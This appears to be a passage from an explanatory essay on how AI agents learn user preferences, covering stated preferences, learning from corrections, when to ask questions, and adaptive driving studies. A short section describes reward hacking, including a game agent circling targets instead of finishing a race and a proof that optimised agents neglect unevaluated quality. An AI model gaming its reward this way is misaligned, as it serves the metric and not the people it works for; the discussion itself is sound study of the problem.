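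The researchers expected the structured agent to learn faster but get less reward in the end, because its program rules out many policies. It learned about a hundred times faster and was still getting more reward after 250,000 iterations. The flat agent could in principle have found a policy at least as good, but it had far too many to search through. At that ratio, if the structured agent needed an hour of simulated driving to learn a change in preferences, the flat agent would need about four days.

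### Measuring what the user values

A passenger cares about feeling safe, while a car measures seconds to impact. Shapiro and Schachter treat this as a version of the principal-agent problem, the economist's name for the difficulty of delegating to someone whose interests differ from yours. Here, the user and the agent also describe the world in different terms.

Their solution, *user-agent value alignment*, has two parts. The agent has *structural alignment* if it can affect the user's utility only through features that it also cares about. Let x be the features in the agent's reward function, y the features the user cares about, and a the agent's behaviour. One way to write the condition is

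P(y | x, a) = P(y | x)

so that once x is known, the agent's behaviour gives no further information about y. Designers can then set the reward for each x to the user's average utility in the situations that go with it:

R(x) = expected value of U(y), given x

It follows that, for any behaviour a,

expected utility = sum over x of P(x | a) × R(x) = expected reward

The behaviour with the highest expected reward therefore also has the highest expected utility. This is *functional alignment*, which means the agent always chooses what the user would prefer it to choose.

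Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a passenger is frightened 60% of the time when the car is 2 seconds from impact, and that fear is worth −10 to him. The designers set the reward for a 2-second reading to −6. If he is frightened only 10% of the time at 4 seconds, they set that reward to −1. The car doesn't need a model of fear, or of why some vehicles frighten him and others don't.

Suppose lane changes also make him carsick. If the reward depends only on time to impact, the car may weave across the freeway to keep its gaps large, which will make him ill. Structural alignment has failed because the reward omits something he cares about. Adding lane changes to x restores it, as long as they are the only other thing that matters to him.

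Designers first give the agent features that can stand in for the ones the user cares about. They then run assessment experiments that match each situation as the agent perceives it with the same situation as the user perceives it, and record how much the user values it. Shapiro showed that this is always possible, because the agent's features can, if necessary, include everything it has done and observed.

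In return, the designers get what Shapiro and Gervasio call the "be all you can be" guarantee. They know before deployment that an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility. Learning from corrections offers no comparable guarantee, because the agent learns by making mistakes early on.

Stating preferences in advance is difficult because the user may have to assess a large number of possibilities. Six features with five levels each give 15,625 combinations. If the user's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, he has to value only 30 levels, but that assumption needs checking. Without good proxy features, the designers may have to use the agent's full history, and six possible actions over just ten cycles give more than 60 million sequences.

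The guarantee also depends on the numbers being right. If the passenger misjudges how much he would mind a lane change, the car will maximise the wrong reward. The link between x and y can also change. A gap of 4 seconds that was comfortable in the dry daytime tests may frighten him at night in the rain, but the reward will still be −1. Shapiro and Gervasio turned to adaptive interfaces partly because Icarus allowed such exchanges with the user only at design time.

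### Telling a language model

With a language model, the user can write "Keep emails short" or "Never accept a meeting before ten" instead of specifying numbers. This takes seconds, and the model usually understands. Getting it to keep following the instruction is harder.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced a test of this called PrefEval. In one example, a user mentions that he doesn't like jazz and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. The questions are chosen so that an ordinary good answer will conflict with the preference. A model that no longer takes the preference into account will therefore nearly always fail.

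Agents still do badly on this test. *Leto* (November 2026) reported that a standalone agent followed the preference in 3.3% of cases, and an agent that retrieved earlier text did so in 13.1%. Dedicated memory systems did better, but they gave the agent the preference in only 12% to 69% of cases, and the agent followed it in only 32% to 56% of those. With Leto, the memory system the paper proposes, the figures were 84% and 64%, so the agent both received and followed the preference in about 54% of cases.

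How the user expresses a preference also matters. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including two GPT-5 models, on 100 invented users. Each preference appeared in four versions, from a direct statement to hints in what the user said about his experiences over several conversations. Answers fitted the preference best after a direct statement and less well as the evidence became more indirect. This favours explicit statements over inference from reactions, although the drop was much clearer for the GPT-5 models. The other models mostly failed to use the preference in any version.

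Guo and colleagues also found that performance fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At the same total length, performance was lower when more of the unrelated conversation came after the preference. Adding one sentence reminding the model to consider the user's past preferences helped the GPT-5 models about as much as more elaborate methods did, though at 247,000 tokens retrieving the relevant passages worked better. These tests of length used only the hinted preferences, so performance may fall more slowly when users state their preferences directly.

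But direct instructions fade over a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research that found significant drift within eight rounds. A common explanation is that the instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text around it grows. *DIAL* (2026) tried to counter this by adjusting the model's internal numbers at every token, much as UPSHIFT does, but the effect still weakened over ten turns. Training on longer conversations kept DIAL's score at 1.33 or above for all ten turns. Without that training, the score was 0.75 at the tenth turn. When the researchers repeated the written instruction in every turn, combining it with the internal adjustment worked best.

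Forgetting may not be the main reason models fail to follow stated preferences. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) had seven models refine research proposals under fixed constraints, and checked separately whether they could restate the constraints and whether they obeyed them. Its central finding is that forgetting does not explain the decline in adherence well. Restating the brief along the way helped some models but not others. This agrees with the results for Leto, where agents often ignored a preference that was in their context.

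The calendar software can enforce a firm rule itself, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's attention. If the software rejects meetings before ten, the agent can't accept one on any turn. In the terms of the separation hypothesis, this moves the rule from the preferences into the legal options. A simple check can enforce "never before ten" but not "keep it friendly".

### Preferences people can't put into numbers

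A common objection to having users state their preferences in advance is that people don't know how much weight they give each factor. In the Palo Alto route study, no linear model fitted all of the drivers' rankings, so a driver who wrote down fixed weights would have been wrong about some of his own choices.

But many useful statements contain no weights. A user can report a nut allergy without working out how to weigh it against cooking time. Even a vague statement about a trade-off can help, because choices don't determine the weights exactly either. The driver's single choice of route was consistent with very different views of how many extra minutes it was worth driving to avoid a turn. He could have said "a couple of minutes at most" and ruled out the highest values before the planner sent him anywhere.

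### Situations nobody thought of

Users also can't list every situation in advance. A language model can fill some of the gaps if it works out the reason behind a preference. For example, Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who prefers cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may well want natural cleaning supplies too. All seven models did worse on such extensions than on the original preferences. A one-sentence reminder improved every model's results on the extensions. Five then did better than they had on the original preferences without the reminder, while the two GPT-5 models still did worse.

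Feedback leaves a different gap, since it covers only what the agent has done or proposed. An agent that plans meals and learns only from reactions has to suggest a dish with nuts before it can find out about an allergy, and the user has to notice the nuts. If the user mentions the allergy at the start, the agent can avoid that first mistake. The difference matters most for events that are both rare and dangerous. Suppose a self-driving car faces a certain emergency once in 1,000 trips. A rule written beforehand applies the first time the emergency happens. A car that relies on feedback will probably still have none about it after a year, because a passenger who makes 200 trips a year has an 82% chance of not encountering it in that time.

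### Rewards that miss the point

Designers also write down goals they don't quite mean. In 2016, OpenAI rewarded a learning agent with points in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score highly by repeatedly circling through the same targets without finishing the race.

Experts make such mistakes even in very small worlds. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a task called Hungry-Thirsty and notes that Booth, Knox and colleagues had already shown that practitioners struggle to design rewards for it. Their 2023 paper, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, identified two faults. Practitioners tuned a reward function until it worked with one learning algorithm, but it could then fail with another. They also tended to score each moment by how good it looked, although the agent would maximise the total score.

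In Hungry-Thirsty, the agent has to drink before it can eat, and the aim is to keep it fed. Suppose a designer chooses reasonable-looking scores of 1 for each step when the agent is fed, 0.6 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats averages 0.6. That is higher than the 0.5 averaged by an agent that walks between the food and the water, if it is fed for half its steps and both hungry and thirsty for the rest.

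In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that, under five assumptions, any optimised agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation leaves out. The assumptions include limited resources and an evaluation that can't cover everything. The carsick passenger is an example, since the car had no reason to make fewer lane changes for him.

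Wang and Huang show that this result holds however the agent is trained, including by learning from human comparisons, so it is as much a problem for learned preferences as for stated ones. A value function fitted to a passenger's corrections will also lack a term for anything he never reacts to. With a written function, someone else can at least notice the omission. The goldfish driver's function has three terms, and a colleague who read it could ask why following distance isn't one of them. Finding the same gap from the car's behaviour would take many hours of riding in it.

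People can also test a written function against their own judgements before an agent uses it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares how the function and the person rank a set of *trajectories*, or courses of events. The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings agree on every pair, −1 when they disagree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half. In the paper's study, practitioners chose a reward function for somebody else, as designers usually do.

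### Preferences that change

A stated preference can also go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on six-month histories of simulated users whose preferences changed after a life event. One user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, then wanted direct advice but never said so. The best model chose the right answer from five options 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random errors.

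That excess is small, and accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty came from something other than changes in preferences. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that five models had all answered wrongly without the history.

To make the rate of preference change realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences before a new experience they had planned, such as a trip, and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of these experiences, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency in how people rate their preferences. The estimate leaves out people whose plans fell through, so it has no comparison group.

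Users can, however, correct a stale statement with another statement. On 200 questions, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 only the relevant conversations, and the models scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. But the user has to realise that her preference has changed and think to mention it. Feedback has an advantage here, because she will object to a Socratic answer whether or not she knows why. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that current memory systems don't reliably track changes in how much freedom a user wants an assistant to have. The amount of freedom she wants may also differ between work and private life.

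### Comparing imagined outcomes

Some of these difficulties come from asking people for numbers. An alternative is to ask them to compare outcomes, which normally requires the agent to have produced some. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found a way around this. Their method, EARS, has two stages:

  1. One language model plays the person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, work out what the system can measure and write a few features as computer code, with a likely range for each. For pandemic lockdowns, these might be the share of people in a critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity.
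  2. The program invents outcomes by picking a random value for every feature within its range. It presents two at a time, such as few critical cases under a long strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. From the answers, it learns a weight for each feature.

The second stage uses the logistic model or a linear program, as the route planners did, and it also selects which pairs of outcomes to ask the user about. In the linear version, the program calculates the smallest and largest difference in value between the two outcomes in a pair, across all the weights that fit the answers so far. The answer will be informative if some of these weights favour one outcome and some the other. Among the pairs that meet this condition, the program selects the one with the widest range. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

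The researchers tested EARS on lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two hidden reward functions for each. They compared it with giving a language model a written description of the goal and having it write the reward function directly. In the version below, another language model read the same description and answered the comparisons for EARS. The figures are alignment coefficients:

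| Hidden goal | Reward function written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: minimise health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: reduce costs and the risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Lockdowns: strict and steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Traffic: highest average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

For the first goal, a coefficient of 0.27 means the written function ranked about 64% of pairs correctly, compared with about 92% for EARS. EARS did worse than direct writing on the other traffic goal, a trade-off between speed and safe distances. Each average comes from only three runs, and some results varied a great deal between runs.

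A more detailed description of the goal often didn't help the language model write a better function. For the first insulin goal, it scored 0.16 with no description and 0.21 with a very detailed one, which another model had written while looking at the hidden function's code. That description contained more than a real user could have supplied, so the difficulty in this case was evidently in turning words into numbers.

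EARS combines the two approaches. People or models name the features, and comparisons set the weights. The agent doesn't have to act, so learning the weights doesn't risk giving anyone the wrong dose of insulin. When the hidden reward function answered the comparisons, EARS needed no more of them than methods that learned from real trajectories. But the main tests used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, many more than a person would want to answer, and no human answered any of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can make sense of imagined outcomes, some of which could never happen. When a language model answers instead, the user only has to write the description, but the result depends on how well the model understands it.

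| | Explicit specification | Learning from action feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Mostly before use, from one sentence to thousands of assessments | Spread over ordinary use, with little extra work each time |
| Coverage | Whatever the author foresaw, including rare and dangerous cases | Whatever the agent has done or proposed while the user was paying attention |
| Typical error | A missing term, a badly chosen number or an instruction the agent ignores | A misread reaction, or one credited to the wrong feature |
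| Inspectability | The user can read and dispute it before the agent acts | Weights on named features are readable, but changes inside a language model mostly aren't |
| Speed of change | A new instruction takes effect at once, but a new reward function requires retraining | Usually takes several reactions, but the user needn't realise that his taste has changed |

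## When should an agent interrupt its user to ask?

When an agent is unsure about one thing, it can stop and ask about it instead of waiting for reactions or having the user state everything in advance. Questions take up the user's time too, so the agent has to decide which ones are worth the interruption.

Suppose a calendar assistant has to book a client meeting. Its best guess is that the user would want Tuesday, but with probability p this is wrong. A mistake would cost him L, and answering a question would cost him c, including the interruption. Going ahead costs p × L on average and asking costs c, so the assistant should ask when

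p × L > c

Suppose L is 10 and c is 2, both in minutes of his time. If p is 0.3, going ahead loses him 3 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If p is 0.1, it loses him 1 minute on average, so the assistant should book Tuesday. The two options are equally good when p is c ÷ L, which is 0.2 here. An agent with a logistic model of its user already has an estimate of p. If the model gives him a 70% chance of preferring Tuesday to the only other free day, p is 0.3.

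The rule assumes that the user's answer removes any chance of error. If a probability q of error remains after the user answers, the question saves only (p − q) × L. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.15, the saving is 1.5 minutes, which is no longer enough to justify asking.

An answer is worth more if it also applies to later decisions. Suppose the same doubt will come up at five meetings, and the guess is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them. Even with p at 0.1, guessing loses an expected 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5 minutes, so the assistant should ask. But if it would learn from his first correction, asking prevents at most one mistake and saves only 1 minute on average. An agent that learns well from corrections therefore needs to ask fewer questions.

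### Mistakes the user can undo

If the user can correct the agent, L is the effort of correcting it plus whatever harm the mistake does first. Here are some made-up figures, again with c = 2:

| Mistake | Effort of correcting | Harm before correction | L | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a private reminder on the wrong day | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never ask |
| Invites twelve people for the wrong day | 5 | 15 | 20 | 10% |
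| Declines a job interview he wanted | 10 | 190 | 200 | 1% |

Asking about the reminder would bother the user more than a mistake would, and if the user moves the reminder to another day, the agent learns about as much as it would from an answer. An agent should therefore learn without asking when a mistake would be minor and reversible, but ask first when a mistake would be serious, even if it is fairly confident.

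This only works if the user notices the mistake. Suppose he notices a misplaced reminder 80% of the time, for a loss of 1, and otherwise misses an appointment, for a loss of 50. Then L is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8, and the agent should ask whenever p is above about 19%.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Often nobody has told the agent to act, so it can also do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out how a program could choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the next step. His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It could then wait, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

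The value of each choice depends on whether he wants the help. These utilities are made up, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1:

| | He wants help | He doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If P is the probability that he wants help, the expected utilities are:

  - Act: 1.0 × P + 0.2 × (1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.8P
  - Ask: 0.8
  - Do nothing: 0.4 × P + 1.0 × (1 − P) = 1 − 0.6P

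The program should do nothing when P is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 75%, and act when it is higher.

These thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. In some situations, asking is never the best choice. Suppose the user is concentrating so hard that any question reduces the utility to 0.6 and an unwanted appointment reduces it to 0. The program should then act if P is above 62.5% and otherwise leave the user alone.

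Several of Horvitz's twelve principles reduce the harm from mistakes or the disruption from questions. One is to do less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the most relevant week and let the user pick. Others are to time offers well and make them easy to dismiss. Users took longer to turn to the calendar after reading long messages than short ones, so LookOut waited longer to make an offer when the message was long. If the user ignored a question, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared.

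LookOut's initial estimates came from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning by recording whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. Users could change the default utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Mutlu still called this the foundational framework for proactive systems in a 2026 design lecture. But Horvitz did not report testing whether people were happier with LookOut's interruptions than without them, so the paper supports the reasoning better than it supports any particular threshold.

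In *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues add the option of postponing a decision. Their calendar agent, PTIME, was meant to learn when to involve each user, and to decide more for itself as they came to trust it. In their sample conversation, Helen wants a group meeting early next week, but her request conflicts with other commitments. PTIME offers four alternatives, including one without Bob and one that overlaps a seminar. She replies that she doesn't mind some overlaps and asks for more options like that one. Helen has told the agent about a preference while booking her meeting, without being asked which constraints matter least.

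### Options that teach the agent something

An agent can often learn what it needs by choosing carefully what to offer. The Adaptive Route Advisor did this by offering a second route calculated from unfamiliar weights. Rogers and colleagues observe that drivers may not know what they value most in a route, so the program may learn more by showing them an actual alternative than by asking about their priorities.

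An alternative route is informative only if the program can't already predict with certainty whether the driver will choose it. Suppose the program has narrowed the value he places on avoiding a turn to between 1.5 and 9.5 minutes. If it offers a route that saves one turn but takes 5.5 minutes longer, either choice cuts the range in half. But if all the values in the range are equally likely, he will turn that route down half the time. The informative alternative is often one he doesn't want. This matters little as long as the program's best guess is also on the list, since he only has to look at one extra route.

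The balance between good options and experiments matters more when the list is short, because each experiment takes the place of a good option. Suppose a calendar assistant can show three slots. It predicts values of 9, 8.8 and 8.7 for three times on Tuesday morning and 6 for Friday at four, but it has no evidence about how this user feels about late Friday meetings. The three Tuesday slots make the best list, but the assistant would learn little from his choice among them. Replacing the third with the Friday slot probably leaves him almost as well off and tests a preference that will affect many later meetings. The assistant would learn more from three experimental slots, but he might reject them all.

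*Active preference learning for personalized calendar scheduling assistance* (Gervasio, Moffitt and colleagues, 2005) describes PLIANT, PTIME's preference learner, which was designed to handle this trade-off. PLIANT uses *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which examples to learn from. An active learner normally picks the most informative examples, but PLIANT's candidates also had to be immediately useful to someone arranging a meeting. In experiments, PLIANT learned users' preferences under various conditions, and its strategies for selecting candidates balanced the two aims differently. No strategy can be best for every user, because someone who schedules two meetings a month benefits less from faster learning than someone who schedules ten a day.

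In later work, the assistant adapted its strategy to the request. It offered a varied set of schedules to learn broad preferences when the options differed widely, and chose candidates that would settle finer preferences when the options were similar. In informal studies, users had little patience with bad suggestions, which were most likely at the start. The developers therefore let users state some general preferences first, and the assistant refined these from their choices.

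### Asking only what affects the decision

Direct questions let an agent learn things that the user's choices would never reveal, but there may be far too many to ask. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) reduce the number by ignoring preferences that wouldn't change the agent's behaviour. Their agent starts with a lower and an upper limit on the reward for each action in each situation, then asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether one of these rewards is at least 6. The user needn't think in numbers, because the agent can rephrase the question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

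While rewards are uncertain, the agent judges each policy by its regret, which is again the value lost by not choosing the best one:

  - **Maximum regret** of a policy: its largest regret under any rewards that are still possible.
  - **Minimax regret**: the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves.

Suppose the limousine is behind a slower car. Staying there is worth 5 to the passenger, and overtaking is worth somewhere between 0 and 12. Staying could leave him up to 7 worse off than overtaking, while overtaking could leave him at most 5 worse off than staying, so overtaking has the smaller maximum regret. Under a more cautious rule, *maximin*, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case, so it would stay behind the slower car however much the passenger might enjoy overtaking.

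Now the limousine asks whether overtaking is worth at least 6. If he says yes, overtaking is certainly better, and if he says no, staying can lose him at most 1. An answer can't reduce a user's loss by more than the maximum regret of the agent's current policy, so the agent should stop asking once that regret falls below c. With c = 2, one question is enough, even though the value of overtaking is still known only to within 6 points. Unlike the p × L rule, this test needs no probabilities, but it can lead the agent to ask about very unlikely possibilities.

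When many rewards are uncertain, the agent also has to choose which one to ask about. For each reward, it multiplies the width of the remaining range by how often the corresponding action comes up, either under its current policy or under the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. It then asks whether the reward with the highest product is above or below the midpoint of its range.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the agent found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and could prove its policy optimal after fewer than 100. By then, the ranges still added up to 68% of their original total. Always asking about the widest range cut this to 16% but improved the policy more slowly. In a problem about dividing computing power between two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action,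 regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and the agent had asked about only 12% of the combinations.

That may be acceptable for setting up a data centre, but it is a lot to ask of a passenger. At c = 2, a hundred questions are as bad for him as 20 mistakes with an L of 10. The simulated users also answered every question correctly. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that real people may confuse the reward for one step with its long-term value, and their method does not address this. A passenger who says overtaking is worth 8 may already be including the value of the clear road ahead, which the agent would then count again.

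### Questions that prompt reflection

These questions also assume that the user has an answer ready. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that in unfamiliar situations people construct their preferences as they think about them. Their system therefore tries to make people think. In the first of two studies, 21 people watched clips of an agent picking apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour:

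  1. The system shows a few very different clips and asks whether the agent is being respectful, and why.
  2. A language model guesses what the user's judgements depend on and suggests other things to consider.
  3. The user replies, and can go back and explain the clips again if his view has changed.
  4. The system shows the clip it is least sure about and asks for another explanation.
  5. A language model then judges new clips using the whole conversation.

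*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the same research, gives an example of the second step. The model guesses that the user cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then suggests that he also consider whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples.

The second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone. In both studies, participants then labelled 50 cases, and the researchers compared several ways of predicting those labels, which guessing would get right about 50% of the time.

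| Method | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue clearly beat plain explanations in the first study (p = 0.002), but the result in the second was borderline (p = 0.05). The gain may not come from reflection, because the dialogue also gave the language model more information, which would help even if the participant's opinion never changed. The studies used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so a current model would probably do better with either kind of input.

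Blair and colleagues' dialogue method needs fewer examples, but it didn't always save time. The dialogue about driving took over 18 minutes on average. At the speed participants labelled cases, 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes, and the labels produced a much better model. The dialogue about respect took 16 minutes, while 30 labels would have taken about eight, but the dialogue gave the better result. Dialogue seems most useful when people differ a lot in what they mean, as they did about respect. The comparison may favour labelling, because participants labelled cases after the dialogue, when they had already thought about the question.

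### Do questions reveal preferences or help to form them?

In interviews, several participants said their idea of respect had changed during the session. They began with simple rules, such as staying in one's own orchard, and broadened them after seeing clips that didn't fit or reading the model's suggestions. Others kept their original view. When offered the chance to go back and explain the clips again, 7 of the 21 participants in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second took it. So the dialogue seems to have helped some people form a preference and others express one they already had.

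This makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the system was partly predicting opinions it had helped to shape. Someone who had never thought about garbage until the model mentioned it might then judge every clip by it. Blair and colleagues could have measured this influence by giving people different suggestions at random and checking whether their definitions diverged, or by asking them again a month later, but they did neither.

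Ordinary use can also form preferences. A driver may discover that he hates turns only after the Route Advisor offers him a route with few of them. But he then drives the route and finds out whether he likes it, whereas nobody in the study dealt with a real apple picker.

The ask-or-act rule assumes that the user already has a preference. If he has none, there is no p to estimate, and the agent has to consider whether forming one is worth his time. On an empty road, the limousine should just pick a lane. But before an assistant starts answering some of the user's messages without him, he should probably think about which ones it should answer, even if that takes him fifteen minutes.

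## Does learning from ordinary use serve users better?

Much of the evidence for learning from feedback comes from simulated users or from how well a model predicts a person's choices. But a model can predict choices well without helping the person. To find out whether learning helps, researchers have to test the agent on real users, with and without learning, and compare the results. Few have done this, and the driving study by Schwager and colleagues is the clearest example.

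### A car that remembers corrections

The study used a simulated copy of a speed controller from production cars. The controller uses a map of the road ahead to slow down for curves and lower speed limits, and it keeps to the legal limit. The driver can override it with the accelerator or brake, or use a lever to shift its set speed, for example by 5 km/h. The standard version does not store these corrections, so someone who finds it too slow in a particular bend has to correct it there every time.

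The same group had earlier found that drivers intervene consistently in certain places, such as a few curves on their commute, but not in similar curves elsewhere. The adaptive version therefore learns a speed for each stretch of road instead of a general driving style. After every drive, it processes the pedal presses in four steps:

  1. It moves the start of each override back, because people react late. The shift is half the length of the override, up to 3 seconds of driving, and less near sharp curves.
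  2. It adjusts the override speeds so that they join up with the speed just before them.
  3. It averages the result with the controller's own speed, because people tend to overreact.
  4. It smooths the average and uses it as the controller's speed on the next drive.

Suppose a driver presses the accelerator between the 100-metre and 140-metre marks, taking the car from 60 to 70 km/h. On the next drive, the car speeds up from the 80-metre mark and does about 65, the average of the two speeds. This is exactly right for a driver who overshoots his preferred speed by as much as the controller falls short of it. A driver who wants 70 gets 65, then 67.5, then 68.75, as long as he keeps correcting the car.

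The program treats lever changes differently. It copies them in full, and if the driver makes one shortly after a new speed limit begins, it applies the change to the whole stretch with that limit.

The researchers, most of whom work at Porsche, recruited 43 regular users of driver assistance systems internally. In a moving-platform simulator, each participant drove the same 4.5 km of winding country road, which took about three and a half minutes. After two practice drives, participants drove twice with the standard controller, overriding it whenever they liked, then once without overriding it, and rated it. They then did the same with the adaptive version, which had already learned from their second standard drive. The researchers had told participants that the controllers adjusted to drivers' preferences in some way, but participants didn't know how the two versions differed.

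| Measure | Standard | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time overriding, by pedal or lever | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Share of time overriding by pedal | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Share of time overriding by lever | 39.76% | 12.42% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Forty participants rated the adaptive version's speeds higher, and three preferred the standard ones. On general satisfaction, 34 favoured the adaptive version, six favoured the standard one and three rated them equally.

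Several drivers therefore liked the adaptive car's speeds better but were happier with the standard car overall. They said this was mainly because the adaptive car didn't show why it chose a speed. The display could show a legal limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of what it had learned. Drivers wanted an icon or a short message explaining why. (The limousine proposed in 2003 would have avoided part of this problem, because it accepted only legal instructions.) The car also learned from accidental inputs, and the drivers affected found it irritating to undo them. Schwager and colleagues suggest learning only from corrections that a driver repeats over several drives, which should filter out accidents but would also slow the learning.

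The fixed order is a serious limitation. By the time participants rated the adaptive version, they had driven the same road eight times, so their ratings may partly reflect familiarity with the road. Familiarity probably doesn't explain everything, since a single update reduced overriding significantly.

The study also lacked two useful comparisons. Nobody drove a car trained on another driver's corrections, so the benefit may not have depended on learning individual tastes. If most participants simply found the standard controller too slow, they might have liked a slightly faster one nearly as much as the one that learned from them. Nobody tried a settings menu either, so although the study is good evidence that a car should remember corrections, it can't show that learning from them is better than asking drivers what they want.

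### How the 2003 predictions fared

Shapiro and Gervasio had planned similar measurements for their limousine. They predicted that corrections would become steadily less frequent with experience. Corrections did become less frequent, at least over a few drives, but each version had only two drives with overrides, which is too few to show a steady decline.

Participants still spent about 23% of the time overriding the adaptive version, and the one-hour session was too short to show whether that share would keep falling or level off. The averaging step would by itself keep some drivers correcting for several drives, because it makes only half of the change they ask for.

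The evidence best supports the prediction that the car would need acceptably few corrections, since overrides from one short drive already made a clear difference. But all the drives were on the same road. The adaptive car learns speeds for particular places, so on a new road it would drive like the standard version, whereas the limousine's weights would have applied on any freeway.

Shapiro and Gervasio also expected extra parameters to make the floor lower but take longer to reach. Schwager and colleagues tested only one learning method, so they can't confirm this. Their car adapted quickly despite having a great many parameters, one speed for every stretch of road, but the test route was short and the car only had to learn a few of them. Across all the roads someone uses in a year, it would need far more corrections than a limousine with a handful of weights.

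### What a falling intervention rate means

Schwager and colleagues measured intervention rates of 54.68% and 22.97%, or about 115 and 48 seconds of overriding on a drive of three and a half minutes. The drivers weren't busy for all of that time. A lever change counts until the next speed limit cancels it, so one flick of the lever can add a minute. Once the adaptive car has stored the change, driving at that same speed no longer counts as overriding. This is reasonable, because the driver no longer has to do anything. It may help explain why overriding by lever fell by 69% and overriding by pedal by only 46%. Another likely reason is that the car copied lever changes in full but averaged pedal presses with its own speed.

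The rate measures how long overrides last, which can differ from how much trouble they cause. Ten quick taps on the accelerator may annoy a driver more than one lever change that lasts a minute but add less to the rate.

In this study, satisfaction rose as the override rate fell, so the car probably suited its drivers better. The group's earlier study on real roads supports this, since drivers who voluntarily intervened more often tended to be less satisfied. But the simulator participants were concentrating on the car for an hour. Over several months, a driver might override less because he has given up correcting the car or because he is looking at his phone.

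One way to tell these cases apart would be to bring back the old behaviour occasionally, where it is safe:

| Why he overrides less | His satisfaction | If the car briefly returns to its old speed |
|---|---|---|
| The car suits him better | Rises | He overrides it again |
| He has given up | Stays low | He notices but lets it pass |
| He is distracted | May not change | He doesn't notice |

Suppose a driver used to correct the car's standard speed in a certain bend eight times out of ten. If he still does so when the car goes back to that speed, he probably approves of the new speed when he leaves it uncorrected. If he now corrects the standard speed only twice out of ten, he may have stopped objecting to it, stopped watching or grown used to it, and the researchers would have to ask him which.

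More overriding can also be a sign that drivers find the learning useful. When a car learns from corrections, each one helps on every later trip instead of for only a few seconds. A driver who knows this has a reason to correct small faults he would otherwise ignore, so his intervention rate might rise at first.

### Shorter conversations about restaurants

An older experiment did have a control group that used the agent just as often but without the learning. *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2004) tested the Adaptive Place Advisor, which helps people choose a restaurant by asking them about things such as cuisine, price and location until it can suggest one of about 1,900 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area.

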